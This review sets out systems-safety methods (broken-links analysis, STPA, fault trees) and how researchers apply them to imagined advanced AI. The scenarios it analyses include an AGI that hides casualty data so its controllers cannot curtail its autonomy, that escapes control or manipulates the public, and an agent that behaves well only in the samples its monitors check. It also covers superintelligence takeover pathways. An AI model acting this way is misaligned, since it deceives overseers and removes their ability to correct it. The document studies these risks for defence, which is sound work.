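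Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes how the system works using three networks. The task network connects activities that follow, accompany, influence or depend on one another. The social network connects the people and things that communicate, such as police officers and traffic cameras. The information network connects the pieces of information these actors use. Analysts then combine the networks in a table that records which information should pass along each link between tasks or between actors.

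In broken-links analysis, the analyst removes each of these flows of information in turn and considers what harm would follow. Stanton and Harvey introduced the method in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* as an alternative to working through lists of human errors. They assume that accidents happen because information does not get through. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after it left harbour without anyone telling the bridge that its bow doors were open.

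Their test case was a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so ships' crews can practise against them. With the help of an officer who knew the exercise, they drew a network of 7 actors with 19 links and another of 10 tasks with 12 links. They broke every link and found 137 risks.

One result shows the reason for studying the whole system. After a Hawk jet hit the sea in 2000, the Navy raised the jets' minimum flying height, and later raised it again. This made the pilots safer, but a jet at that height is a poor imitation of a missile skimming the waves. The ships' crews therefore got less realistic training and would be in more danger in a real attack. An assessment of the aircraft alone would have shown only the improvement in pilot safety.

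Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors in the Sunshine Coast team, makes the same argument about AI in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. He says safety controls must cover all the interactions within a system, as well as the AI itself.

### An AGI that runs the roads

The team's most detailed study, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), is about road transport. It describes an imagined system called MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, a government-owned AGI that runs the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, electronic signs, road infrastructure and surveillance systems, but it also has to deal with semi-autonomous and manually driven cars. Its goals are to prevent deaths and injuries, reduce congestion, protect the environment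 and keep the system affordable. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

The eight authors built this world over three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current jobs in road transport an AGI could take over. In the other two, they drew an abstraction hierarchy, using their existing model of how Australia controls its road system. They also considered privacy, fairness and whether the public would trust MILTON. Six of them then met for two days to draw the EAST networks. The remaining two authors reviewed the result, and the six kept revising it until they agreed.

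The task network has five large tasks, which contain 37 smaller ones: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. People monitor only the management of the AGI. The social network has 33 actors, including MILTON, police, cyclists, insurers, phone apps and social media. The information network has 41 items. Some are routine, such as traffic status and crash data. Others concern MILTON itself, such as its plans and its "imagination", the team's term for its simulations of possible courses of action.

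McLean and colleagues calculated the density of each network, which is the share of possible links that exist. If a network has $n$ items and $L$ one-way links, the density is

$$D = \frac{L}{n(n-1)}$$

because each item could have a link to every item except itself. Five tasks could have 5 × 4 = 20 links. The team drew 15, so the density is 15/20, or 0.75. The social network has 546 of its 1,056 possible links, or about half, and the information network has about a quarter. McLean and colleagues infer from the task network's high density that a problem in one task would quickly affect the others. If MILTON monitors the roads badly, for instance, it will also operate them badly.

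They also measured how prominent each item is, by counting its incoming and outgoing links, how few steps separate it from the others, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two of them. These measures identified phone apps, the police and social media as key actors, while MILTON's human controllers scored below average on all four. The measures favour actors with many connections, but those actors are not always the most important for safety. A government that used the measures to decide where to put safeguards might start with phone apps and neglect the few people whose job is to supervise the AGI.

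### From missing information to harm

One link in the social network runs from MILTON to the state government and should carry, among other things, data on crashes and injuries. To break the link, the analyst supposes that the data never arrives. Connected autonomous vehicles may be colliding with each other in some new way, but the government can't see the trend. It therefore leaves its road safety policy unchanged, and people continue to die in crashes it could have prevented. The analyst records this as a safety risk and goes on to the next item.

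The same link should also carry financial and environmental data. Without financial data, the government makes bad budget decisions, and without environmental data, it can't manage the damage roads do to the environment. Each missing item produces its own risk, which is how 15 links between tasks led to 141 risks. Some of these failures can happen without AGI. For example, McLean and colleagues point out that police today often collect crash data for legal purposes, so the data may lack what researchers need to prevent future crashes.

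Breaks between MILTON and its controllers are more alarming. If MILTON's plans don't reach the controllers, they can't check whether it is planning to do what it should. If its explanations don't reach them, they may reject good advice because they don't trust it. MILTON's managers must also send it objective functions, which formally state its goals. If those never arrive, it may act on goals of its own and escape human control to pursue them.

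McLean and colleagues allow that some of these failures could be deliberate. MILTON might withhold figures showing a rise in deaths or emissions, because its controllers could respond by taking away some of its functions or autonomy.

### What the 363 risks amount to

The team found 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. They sorted them into these categories:

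| Category | From tasks | From actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals in the last column add up to 488 because one risk can belong to several categories. For example, if MILTON doesn't know the status of the vehicles connected to it, it can't manage them safely or efficiently. McLean and colleagues write that more than 80% of the risks concern safety or efficiency. The totals for those two categories add up to 87% of the 363 risks, but that sum counts every risk with both labels twice, so the true share could be lower.

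These numbers don't measure likelihood or severity. One of the 183 safety risks might mean a few more minor collisions, while one of the 21 risks of removal from human control might be irreversible. The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divided the information. If they had listed crashes and injuries as two items instead of one, every link that carried both would have produced an extra risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the study lists scenarios and gives a rough idea of the damage, but it doesn't give probabilities.

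McLean and colleagues present the effect on learning as a core finding. They also labelled the risks by whether the missing information would stop MILTON, the road system or both from improving. Those labels cover 362 of the 363 risks, so they hardly distinguish one risk from another. As the team partly concedes, a system that learns from data will obviously learn less when some of it is missing.

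The result on public relations is more informative, because earlier writing on AGI risk had not mentioned public relations. MILTON needs the public to accept constant surveillance and follow its advice. If people don't hear how well it is performing, they may stop trusting it, and the government may have to remove it. An engineer who examined only the AI would probably miss this. Still, the team had made public relations one of only five tasks and connected it to all the others, so the high count partly reflects how they drew the network.

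The findings on human control are the most useful for a designer. McLean and colleagues give five examples of risks to human control, drawn from the social network, and all five involve the link from MILTON to its controllers. They infer that the controllers must be able to see what the AGI knows, is simulating and plans to do. This requirement is more specific than "keep the AGI under control", so an engineer can try to meet it.

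The team analysed only the social network's links to and from MILTON, leaving out those between, say, insurers and drivers. MILTON has 19 outgoing links and 12 incoming ones, according to its published scores. If the team broke only those, it examined 31 of the 546 links, or less than 6%. The published description is inconsistent with that total, because it limits the social network to MILTON's own links, of which there could be at most 64. The team probably calculated the density for a larger network than the one whose links it broke.

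McLean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the other actors' links and describe their results as a subset of the possible risks. They also left out the dangers of connecting MILTON to the internet, and they broke one link at a time, although a real accident may involve several failures together. Stanton and Harvey had already proposed breaking links in combination, but that adds a lot of work, because 31 links make 465 pairs.

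### A combat aircraft and broken nodes

The team also imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI, and published its first results on the aircraft before the MILTON study. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) began with broken-nodes analysis, which uses the abstraction hierarchy instead of the networks. The analyst supposes that one item in the hierarchy fails, such as an object, a function or a value, and considers how this would affect the rest of the system.

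The analyst could break "a fair share for neighbouring hospitals" in the supply AI's hierarchy. The AI would then keep its own hospital's shelves full and meet its cost and shortage targets while patients elsewhere went without antibiotics. This would happen even if everyone had all the information they needed, so an analyst who only broke links might never think of it.

The team found that the most critical risks from the aircraft arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or when it became superintelligent and people could no longer manage it, rather than when it performed poorly. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Summoning the demon?* after applying three methods to the aircraft. Since the same people were studying the same imaginary aircraft, the agreement adds little independent support.

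The full study, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), followed a year later. It used both broken nodes and broken links, and grouped the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Enfeeblement usually means that people come to depend on machines and lose the ability to manage without them. Salmon and colleagues expect the armed forces' existing design processes to deal with most of the performance risks. For the other categories, they call for new safeguards on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system.

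They also conclude that conventional safety management has never encountered two of these categories, goal alignment and superintelligence. This is easy to accept for superintelligence, since no safety manager has had to deal with a machine that can outthink humans. But goal alignment has a closer precedent than they allow, in the background to the Hawk study. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Stanton and Harvey recount that the official review found the organisation had shifted towards business and financial targets at the expense of safety and airworthiness.

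Safety managers have seen a system pursue its goals at the expense of other values, but that system was made up of people. The lesson about targets applies to AGI better than the remedy that followed. After the Nimrod review, the British armed forces made named individuals accountable for risks to life. An AGI has no career or reputation to lose, so this remedy would work only on the people around it.

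### A fully informed system with the wrong goal

Broken-links analysis looks for information that fails to arrive. If every link in MILTON's world worked, all 41 kinds of information would reach everyone who needs them. MILTON would then have information showing that roads kill and injure people, cost a great deal and pollute the air. McLean and colleagues suggest that it might eventually recommend getting rid of the road transport system.

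They also describe how MILTON might get rid of human drivers. It could run a social media campaign about the dangers of cars that are not connected to it, lobby the government, influence insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads less usable for people who drive themselves. All of these plans depend on very effective communication. The team got the idea from the shape of the network. MILTON has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it has to influence them through apps and the media, and the team realised that it could use the same channels to manipulate people. The EAST diagram therefore helped reveal the danger, but breaking its links did not.

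The method treats goals as information, since the objective functions are one of the 41 items, but breaking that link only shows what might happen if MILTON received no goals. People who worry about misalignment are mostly concerned with badly chosen goals that a system receives correctly, or with training that gives a system a different goal from the intended one, as with the agent that ignored the coin.

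The premise can be stretched to cover these cases. Stanton and Harvey hold that most or all accidents result "at least in part" from a failure to communicate, and one could describe a badly chosen goal as the designers' failure to communicate what they wanted. But the analyst's table would still have no row prompting anyone to ask whether the goal was wrong.

The method is better at finding places where people could lose oversight. If MILTON's plans don't reach its controllers, the danger is much the same whether a cable has failed or MILTON is hiding the plans, so the analyst doesn't have to guess at its motives. But an intact link doesn't guarantee control. McLean and colleagues warn that MILTON might merge its 37 sub-tasks into combinations that make no sense to the people working with it. The controllers could then receive all of its plans without understanding them.

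Even if MILTON's controllers understood the plans, they would have to act in time. The controllers in the free flight exercise knew at once that an aircraft had lost its radio, but couldn't agree on when or how to step in. MILTON's controllers would have a similar job, since they watch while MILTON runs the roads. If they intervened early, they might disrupt traffic across the state over a harmless plan, but if they waited for proof that a plan was harmful, MILTON might already have carried it out. An exercise with real traffic managers could explore this problem much better than a table of missing information.

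Analysts could easily fix part of this problem by borrowing the guidewords of a hazard and operability study and asking, for each link, what would happen if the information were false, late or excessive, as well as missing. That would cover deception and overload, but it would not reveal a wrong goal. Broken-nodes analysis comes closer, because the analyst has to consider what would happen if the AGI neglected each value in the hierarchy. However, it covers only values that somebody has written down, so if nobody lists people's freedom to drive their own cars, the analysis will not consider what happens when the AGI neglects it.

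### How far to trust the analysts

The same eight people invented MILTON, drew its networks and decided how it would fail. They also used existing literature about AGI, including their own 2021 review, which already had escape from human control as a category of risk. Their information network includes items such as "AGI awareness" and "threats from AGI", which would not appear in a diagram of an ordinary traffic system. The 21 risks of removal from human control therefore show where in a road system an already feared danger could arise, but they are not new evidence that an AGI would try to escape.

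Scott McLean broke the links on his own, then Salmon reviewed the results, followed by the others. Reviewers can easily correct mistakes in a finished table but are less likely to notice missing risks. The team resolved disagreements through discussion but did not report how many there were, so readers can't tell how much the list depends on who wrote the first draft.

McLean and colleagues concede that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They argue that they had to imagine a system because no AGI exists, and that there are no experts to consult because nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads. They add that members of the team developed EAST and broken-links analysis and understand both methods thoroughly, and that the team has long experience of research on road safety and new vehicle technology.

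The first reply is fair. The second and third are good reasons to believe that the team applied the method properly and knows how roads work, but they don't show that the method finds the right risks.

The last is the weakest. Dekker and Woods had no experts in free flight either, so they recruited working controllers and pilots and taught them the future rules. Stanton and Harvey showed their networks to the officer who had described the exercise, and revised the networks in response. The MILTON team could have invited traffic-control staff, police officers and AI engineers. By Dekker and Woods's standard for envisioned worlds, the study made a serious attempt to pose realistic problems but lacked practitioners to work on them.

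In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) evaluated broken-links analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Net-HARMS, a related method for finding risks in tasks and in how those risks interact. They tested reliability by checking whether the same analyst got the same results on a second attempt, and validity by comparing the results with a benchmark. Both tests used signal detection theory, which accounts for the risks an analyst correctly identifies, the ones they miss and the false ones they report.

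All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity. STPA identified the most risks, but the differences in performance were not statistically significant. Stanton and Salmon took part in both this test and the MILTON study, so the people who promote broken-links analysis have also published evidence of its weakness. Hulme and colleagues argue that the methods are still worth using if researchers extend them to make them more reliable and accurate.

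That is reasonable for a method meant to suggest things to worry about, since an analyst who finds half the dangers has still found some that nobody had considered. It would be much less reasonable to treat the result as a complete list, or to infer that a system is safe because the analysis found few problems. Stanton and Harvey accept that nobody can know whether such an analysis is exhaustive, and advise people to assume that it isn't.

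*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared the Net-HARMS results of two groups of participants with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' results. Two of the researchers had written the expert analysis, and other specialists had reviewed it, so "validity" here means agreement with a small group of experts. Even so, the result suggests an inexpensive way for a team studying an imagined AGI to improve its analysis. Several people could break the links separately and combine their lists before anybody reviews them. If the lists differed widely, that would give the team a rough idea of how much each person had missed.

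Pooling cannot correct a mistake in the imagined world itself. McLean and colleagues set their study in 2050 because that fitted the forecasts of the time, and they gave MILTON to a government. If AGI arrives in the next few years, people will still be driving most cars, and the system's owner may be a company that sells it to several states. The model would then lose some links, including many of those to autonomous vehicles, and gain others, such as the one between the company and its shareholders. If a second team built that version without looking at the first list of risks, any risk that appeared in both studies would deserve more confidence than either study could justify alone.

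## Analysing how supervision fails: System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how the people or machines in charge of a system could fail to keep it safe. Broken-links analysis covers information that never reaches MILTON's controllers. STPA also covers the orders the controllers give, which might be wrong, come too late or have no effect. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed the method since 2004. Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry use it, and several groups have recently tried it on AI.

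### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) focus mostly on parts that break. Leveson's premise is that an accident can also happen when every part works as designed, because nothing kept the whole system within safe limits. She calls this model of accidents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The team that imagined MILTON drew on a STAMP model of Australian roads.

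The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors were so sensitive that they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but it was not in the software requirements. The programmers had also started the landing software early, to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the false signal came. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

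A milder case occurred on car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled the company's cars when they travelled by ferry, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed the cars.

In STPA, a controller is a person or machine that directs a controlled process. The controller sends commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It uses the feedback to form a process model, its picture of the controlled process, and chooses the next command based on that model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies these terms to a lander crash. The feedback is a false touchdown signal, which gives the computer a process model in which the craft is on the ground. The computer then switches off the engines, which would have been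 the right control action if the model had been correct.

### The four steps, applied to the supply AI

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. For the hospital's supply AI, these could be a patient's death and a large waste of money. They then draw a boundary around everything the hospital can influence, which includes the AI, the supply manager and the pharmacists but not the suppliers' factories. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system inside that boundary that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. "The hospital holds too little blood for a major emergency" is a hazard even on days when no emergency happens. A faulty stock database is only a possible cause of that hazard, and a fire at a supplier's factory is a condition outside the boundary. The analysts then turn each hazard into a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "the hospital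 must always hold enough blood for a major emergency."

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with controllers above the things they direct. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The supply manager is above the AI. She can approve or reject orders and suspend automatic ordering, and the AI sends her stock reports and alerts. The AI directs the robot carts. A downward arrow means that a controller can send a command, but the recipient may not obey it.

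Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw. Here, everything the manager knows about stock comes from the AI, so if the AI counts expired blood as available, she will too. A pharmacist could give her an independent check by counting the blood by hand each week and reporting directly to her. Analysts can begin with just one controller, one command and one controlled process, so they can use STPA on a system that is still only an idea.

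In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the manager's power to suspend automatic ordering, after which pharmacists order by hand:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI is counting expired blood, and the manager leaves automatic ordering on |
| Given wrongly | The manager suspends correct orders during an emergency, and the pharmacists can't keep up |
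| Too early or too late | She suspends ordering after the day's deadline for blood deliveries has passed |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | She turns ordering back on before anyone has corrected the count |

Whether suspending the AI is safe depends on the circumstances, so every entry has to state them. The analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, such as a reserve of blood at a neighbouring hospital, because the safeguard might fail too. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but a team can still overlook a dangerous circumstance that belongs under one of them.

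The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The manager might leave ordering on if her process model is wrong because the AI's report includes the expired blood. Her procedures could be poor, if she is supposed to step in only when a ward complains. Or the finance director, who is above her in the diagram, may have told her not to suspend ordering before the end of the quarter. Analysts also consider good commands that don't work. The manager might suspend ordering in time, but if the AI has already cancelled next week's blood deliveries, that won't restore them.

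A scenario that stops at "the manager lacked information" is unfinished, because nobody can fix the problem without knowing why she lacked it. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### Prompts for losing control of an AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote a set of prompts for analysts whose system contains AI. They considered a simple loop in which people supervise such a system while it is in use, and asked how an advanced AI could make each part of the loop fail, including the "actuators" (the means of carrying out commands) and the "sensors" (the means of collecting feedback).

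| Part of the loop | Examples of the prompts |
|---|---|
| The controllers' rules for deciding | Safety rules are missing or out of date; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax the rules after a lucky spell without accidents; the AI acts faster than they can |
| The controllers' process model | They are wrong about the AI's goals; they over- or underestimate its abilities; it behaves well only during tests; conditions have changed since its training |
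| The controlled process | The AI obeys only commands that suit its goals; it ranks its goals differently from its designers; it refuses a command because it judges that obeying would be dangerous |
| Actuators and sensors | Commands or feedback arrive late or not at all; the AI treats a genuine controller as an impostor |

AI safety researchers already knew about most of these worries. The table links each one to a place in the loop where an engineer might be able to address it. The prompt about refusing dangerous commands is less familiar, because it covers cases in which the AI is right and the people are wrong.

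Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can change the terms the AI looks for, update it or take it out of service. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

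One unsafe control action is taking a faulty agent out of service too late. In one loss scenario, approval and testing might delay an update while the plotters switch to new code words. In another, an agent that learned to value privacy in training might not flag a conversation if doing so would identify someone. In a third, an agent might find patterns that predict plots better than the official terms and use those instead. The controllers would notice that it was ignoring the terms and force it to use them, which would make an attack more likely.

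In the most worrying scenario, the agent predicts which conversations the controllers will sample and follows instructions only in those. The samples then look excellent, so the check that should reveal the problem instead makes the controllers more confident, and they see no reason to step in.

Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to use and that many of its general prompts fitted the case. This is weak evidence, because the same team wrote the prompts, invented the agency and did the analysis, and they did not compare their framework with any other. The results also depend heavily on the first step, naming the losses. The team named only one, the bomb, so harm to innocent people whom the agent wrongly flags hardly appears in the analysis.

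### What the prompts leave out

Barrett and colleagues exclude systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, and systems with no single controller. The framework would therefore not cover the rush for antibiotics among copies of the supply AI. Barrett and colleagues also say the framework does not address alignment. The prompts include misaligned goals as something the controllers may fail to notice, but don't help anyone discover or correct an AI's goals.

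They call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AGI, and note that no evidence can exist yet. Their argument for trying is that engineers have already used STPA on organisations in which a weaker intelligence, such as a chief executive, directs a much greater one, made up of thousands of employees. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because an AI may differ from a workforce in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. Employees also have their own interests and often disagree, which makes it hard to keep a plan secret, whereas copies of one model might not disagree at all.

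Barrett and colleagues suggest that if AGI turned out to be uncontrollable, modelling its control structure could help designers see that they should not build it. That would be valuable, but the diagram alone would not reveal the problem, because analysts can draw an arrow labelled "switch off" whether or not the command would work. To find out that it would not, they would need to know a good deal about the AI, and nobody has that knowledge about a system that does not exist.

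*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a case closer to current practice, a generic AI developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. One unsafe control action in the analysis is a shutdown command that comes after the AI has already done harm. Even with a shutdown switch that works perfectly, the command could come too late because the company's approval process is slow or because the warning is waiting in a queue.

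### Comparisons with other methods

Working through a loop in this way seems likely to turn up more than an open discussion would, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Leveson and Thomas go much further, claiming that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, and took much less time and money. However, they developed the method, and they support the claim by pointing to workshop presentations rather than giving figures.

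In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested part of this claim by comparing STPA with FMEA and with fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

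| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead in the share of requirements found and the extra time it took were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The result supports the claim that STPA finds more but contradicts the claim that it is quicker, at least for beginners. The extra time does not fully explain the lead, because the STPA groups still listed about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with more time.

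The three shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the lists together without removing requirements that appeared on more than one. If so, the 44% figure measures how long the STPA lists were compared with the others, but not how many real requirements the students missed. The experiment also produced only nine group reports, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

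Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study, in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's recommended process. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so the method's inventor was again one of its judges. STPA also found the most risks in the test by Hulme and colleagues, though not by a significant margin.

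These studies suggest that STPA likely identifies more dangers than older methods in systems that rely on software. They provide much less evidence about whether it finds the most important ones. They also examined systems such as train doors and anti-lock brakes, which have no goals of their own, so the findings may not apply to AGI.

### No probabilities and a lot of work

STPA deliberately produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method. They argue that failure rates make sense only for things that fail at random, and that software and people do not. Calculated rates can also be badly wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

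Still, a hospital that has 40 loss scenarios and enough money to deal with five needs a way to choose. It can rank them by the losses they lead to, because analysts trace every unsafe control action back to a hazard and a loss. But this won't help much if most of the scenarios end with a patient's death. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings. They say that estimating likelihood would require operating data that developers don't publish, and they leave the ranking to somebody inside the company. That is sensible, but until somebody does the ranking, STPA can show how a system might become unsafe but not whether it is safe enough to use.

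The method is also laborious. A diagram with 30 commands requires 120 checks in the third step alone, and each unsafe control action may need several loss scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than doubt about the method's value, as the main constraint on efforts to build STPA into engineering from the start. But the analysis can prevent serious failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service and found defects. If the company had found them by doing the analysis at the outset, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

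Language models can do some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to draft loss scenarios and another to group them, but warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. A developer would need to be especially careful if a copy of the model under study drafted the scenarios.

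### Mistakes in the diagram

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing who controls whom rarely does much damage. Analysts who mistake a command for feedback will skip it in the third step but find the same problem in the fourth, when they look at missing or late feedback. Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is more serious. If the supply AI can email the finance director and nobody has drawn that connection, the team may never consider what the AI could persuade him to do.

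Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say that STPA makes the judgements easy to check but does not remove them. Someone outside the team has to do the checking, preferably someone who works with the system every day.

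STPA is harder to apply to a neural network than to an automatic brake, because the network learns its behaviour in training and has no list of rules for engineers to read. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, says that analysts have to reinterpret the method's steps for neural-network controllers.

### When the AI can influence its controllers

Unlike a brake, an advanced AI may have a detailed picture of the people who supervise it. STPA can handle part of this problem because it does not assume that any component in the diagram will follow commands. For security studies, Leveson and Thomas also have analysts consider whether an adversary could forge, block or alter each message in the loop. A team studying the supply AI could treat the AI itself as the adversary and consider whether it could do the same to its stock reports.

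Supervision is harder when an AI acts much faster than its controllers. Barrett and colleagues point out that the controllers then can't wait for feedback and have to predict what the AI will do. Their predictions of such a complex system may be poor, especially if it is working against them.

An AI that can influence people also blurs the distinction between commands and feedback. Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, whereas a sensor can provide feedback without having a goal. If the supply AI learns to word its alerts so that the manager always approves its orders, it is controlling the manager by that definition, even though the alerts still point upwards in the diagram as feedback. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call "control inversion", but their framework covers only loops with human controllers.

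A team could deal with this by drawing the loop again with the roles reversed. The AI would be the controller, the manager would be the controlled process, and her approvals would be the feedback. The four types of unsafe control action would then apply to the AI's messages. Analysts would ask which alerts it could withhold, send wrongly, delay or repeat for so long that she stopped checking its orders. This should work reasonably well for an AI whose tactics the analysts can imagine. If the AI were much better at persuasion than they are, they would probably miss some of its most effective methods.

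## Tracing a catastrophe back to its causes with fault trees

Fault trees are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Unlike STPA, they can include probabilities, so they can help the hospital with 40 loss scenarios decide which to deal with first. The Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the method, according to Jackson and colleagues. Since then, a few researchers have drawn similar diagrams for catastrophes caused by AI.

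### Gates, cut sets and arithmetic

Suppose the hospital with the supply AI wants to know how likely its operating theatre is to run out of usable blood this year. Running out is the "top event" of the tree. A shortage could happen because the AI counts expired blood as usable (probability 0.1) or because a supplier misses a delivery (0.2). Either is enough, so an OR gate connects them. The supply manager usually spots a shortage and borrows blood from a neighbouring hospital, but she misses it with probability 0.3. The theatre runs out only if there is a shortage and she misses it, so an AND gate connects those two events.

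If all three events are independent, the analyst finds the chance of a shortage by subtracting the chance that neither cause occurs from 1, and then multiplies by the chance that the manager misses it:

$$P(\text{shortage}) = 1 - (1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.2) = 0.28$$

$$P(\text{theatre runs out}) = 0.28 \times 0.3 = 0.084$$

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The two in this tree are a miscount that the manager misses and a failed delivery that she misses. Both require her check to fail, which suggests improving it first. Halving her failure rate would cut the risk to 0.042, while eliminating miscounts would cut it only to 0.06.

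But the manager's stock figures come from the AI, so a miscount also hides the shortage from her, and she might miss it with probability 0.9. If only the delivery fails, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, she still misses it with probability 0.3. The answer becomes

$$P(\text{theatre runs out}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.3 = 0.144$$

The risk has risen by about 70%, although neither cause has become more common. Eliminating miscounts is now the better repair, since it cuts the risk to 0.06, while halving the manager's failure rates cuts it only to 0.072. An analyst who assumed independence would have chosen the wrong repair. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, can represent them.

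An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as a missed delivery. At each safeguard, it splits into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. If the manager has a 0.3 chance of missing the shortage, and the surgeons then have, say, a 0.2 chance of not noticing it before they operate, multiplying the two gives a 6% chance that a missed delivery ends with a patient on the table and no blood. Engineers often combine the two diagrams, using an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard is to fail.

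### A fault tree for superintelligence

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for an AI that takes control from humanity. The AI is an artificial superintelligence, meaning it is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They consider only superintelligences that arise when a "seed AI" repeatedly improves itself, a process they call takeoff. The tree's top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction. The AND gate below it requires both that the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and that it acts unsafely.

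Each of these has three requirements, so a catastrophe needs six things to be true at once:

| Gaining the advantage | Acting unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | People fail to make the AI's goals safe |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely |

The lower layers of the fault tree describe the causes in more detail. A seed AI could have a new design or copy a whole human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation, and all three steps have to succeed. A takeoff could be hard, meaning too fast for people to intervene, or soft. It could also depend on more hardware, faster hardware or better software. A superintelligence could escape its containment, or its developers might not have contained it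 at all.

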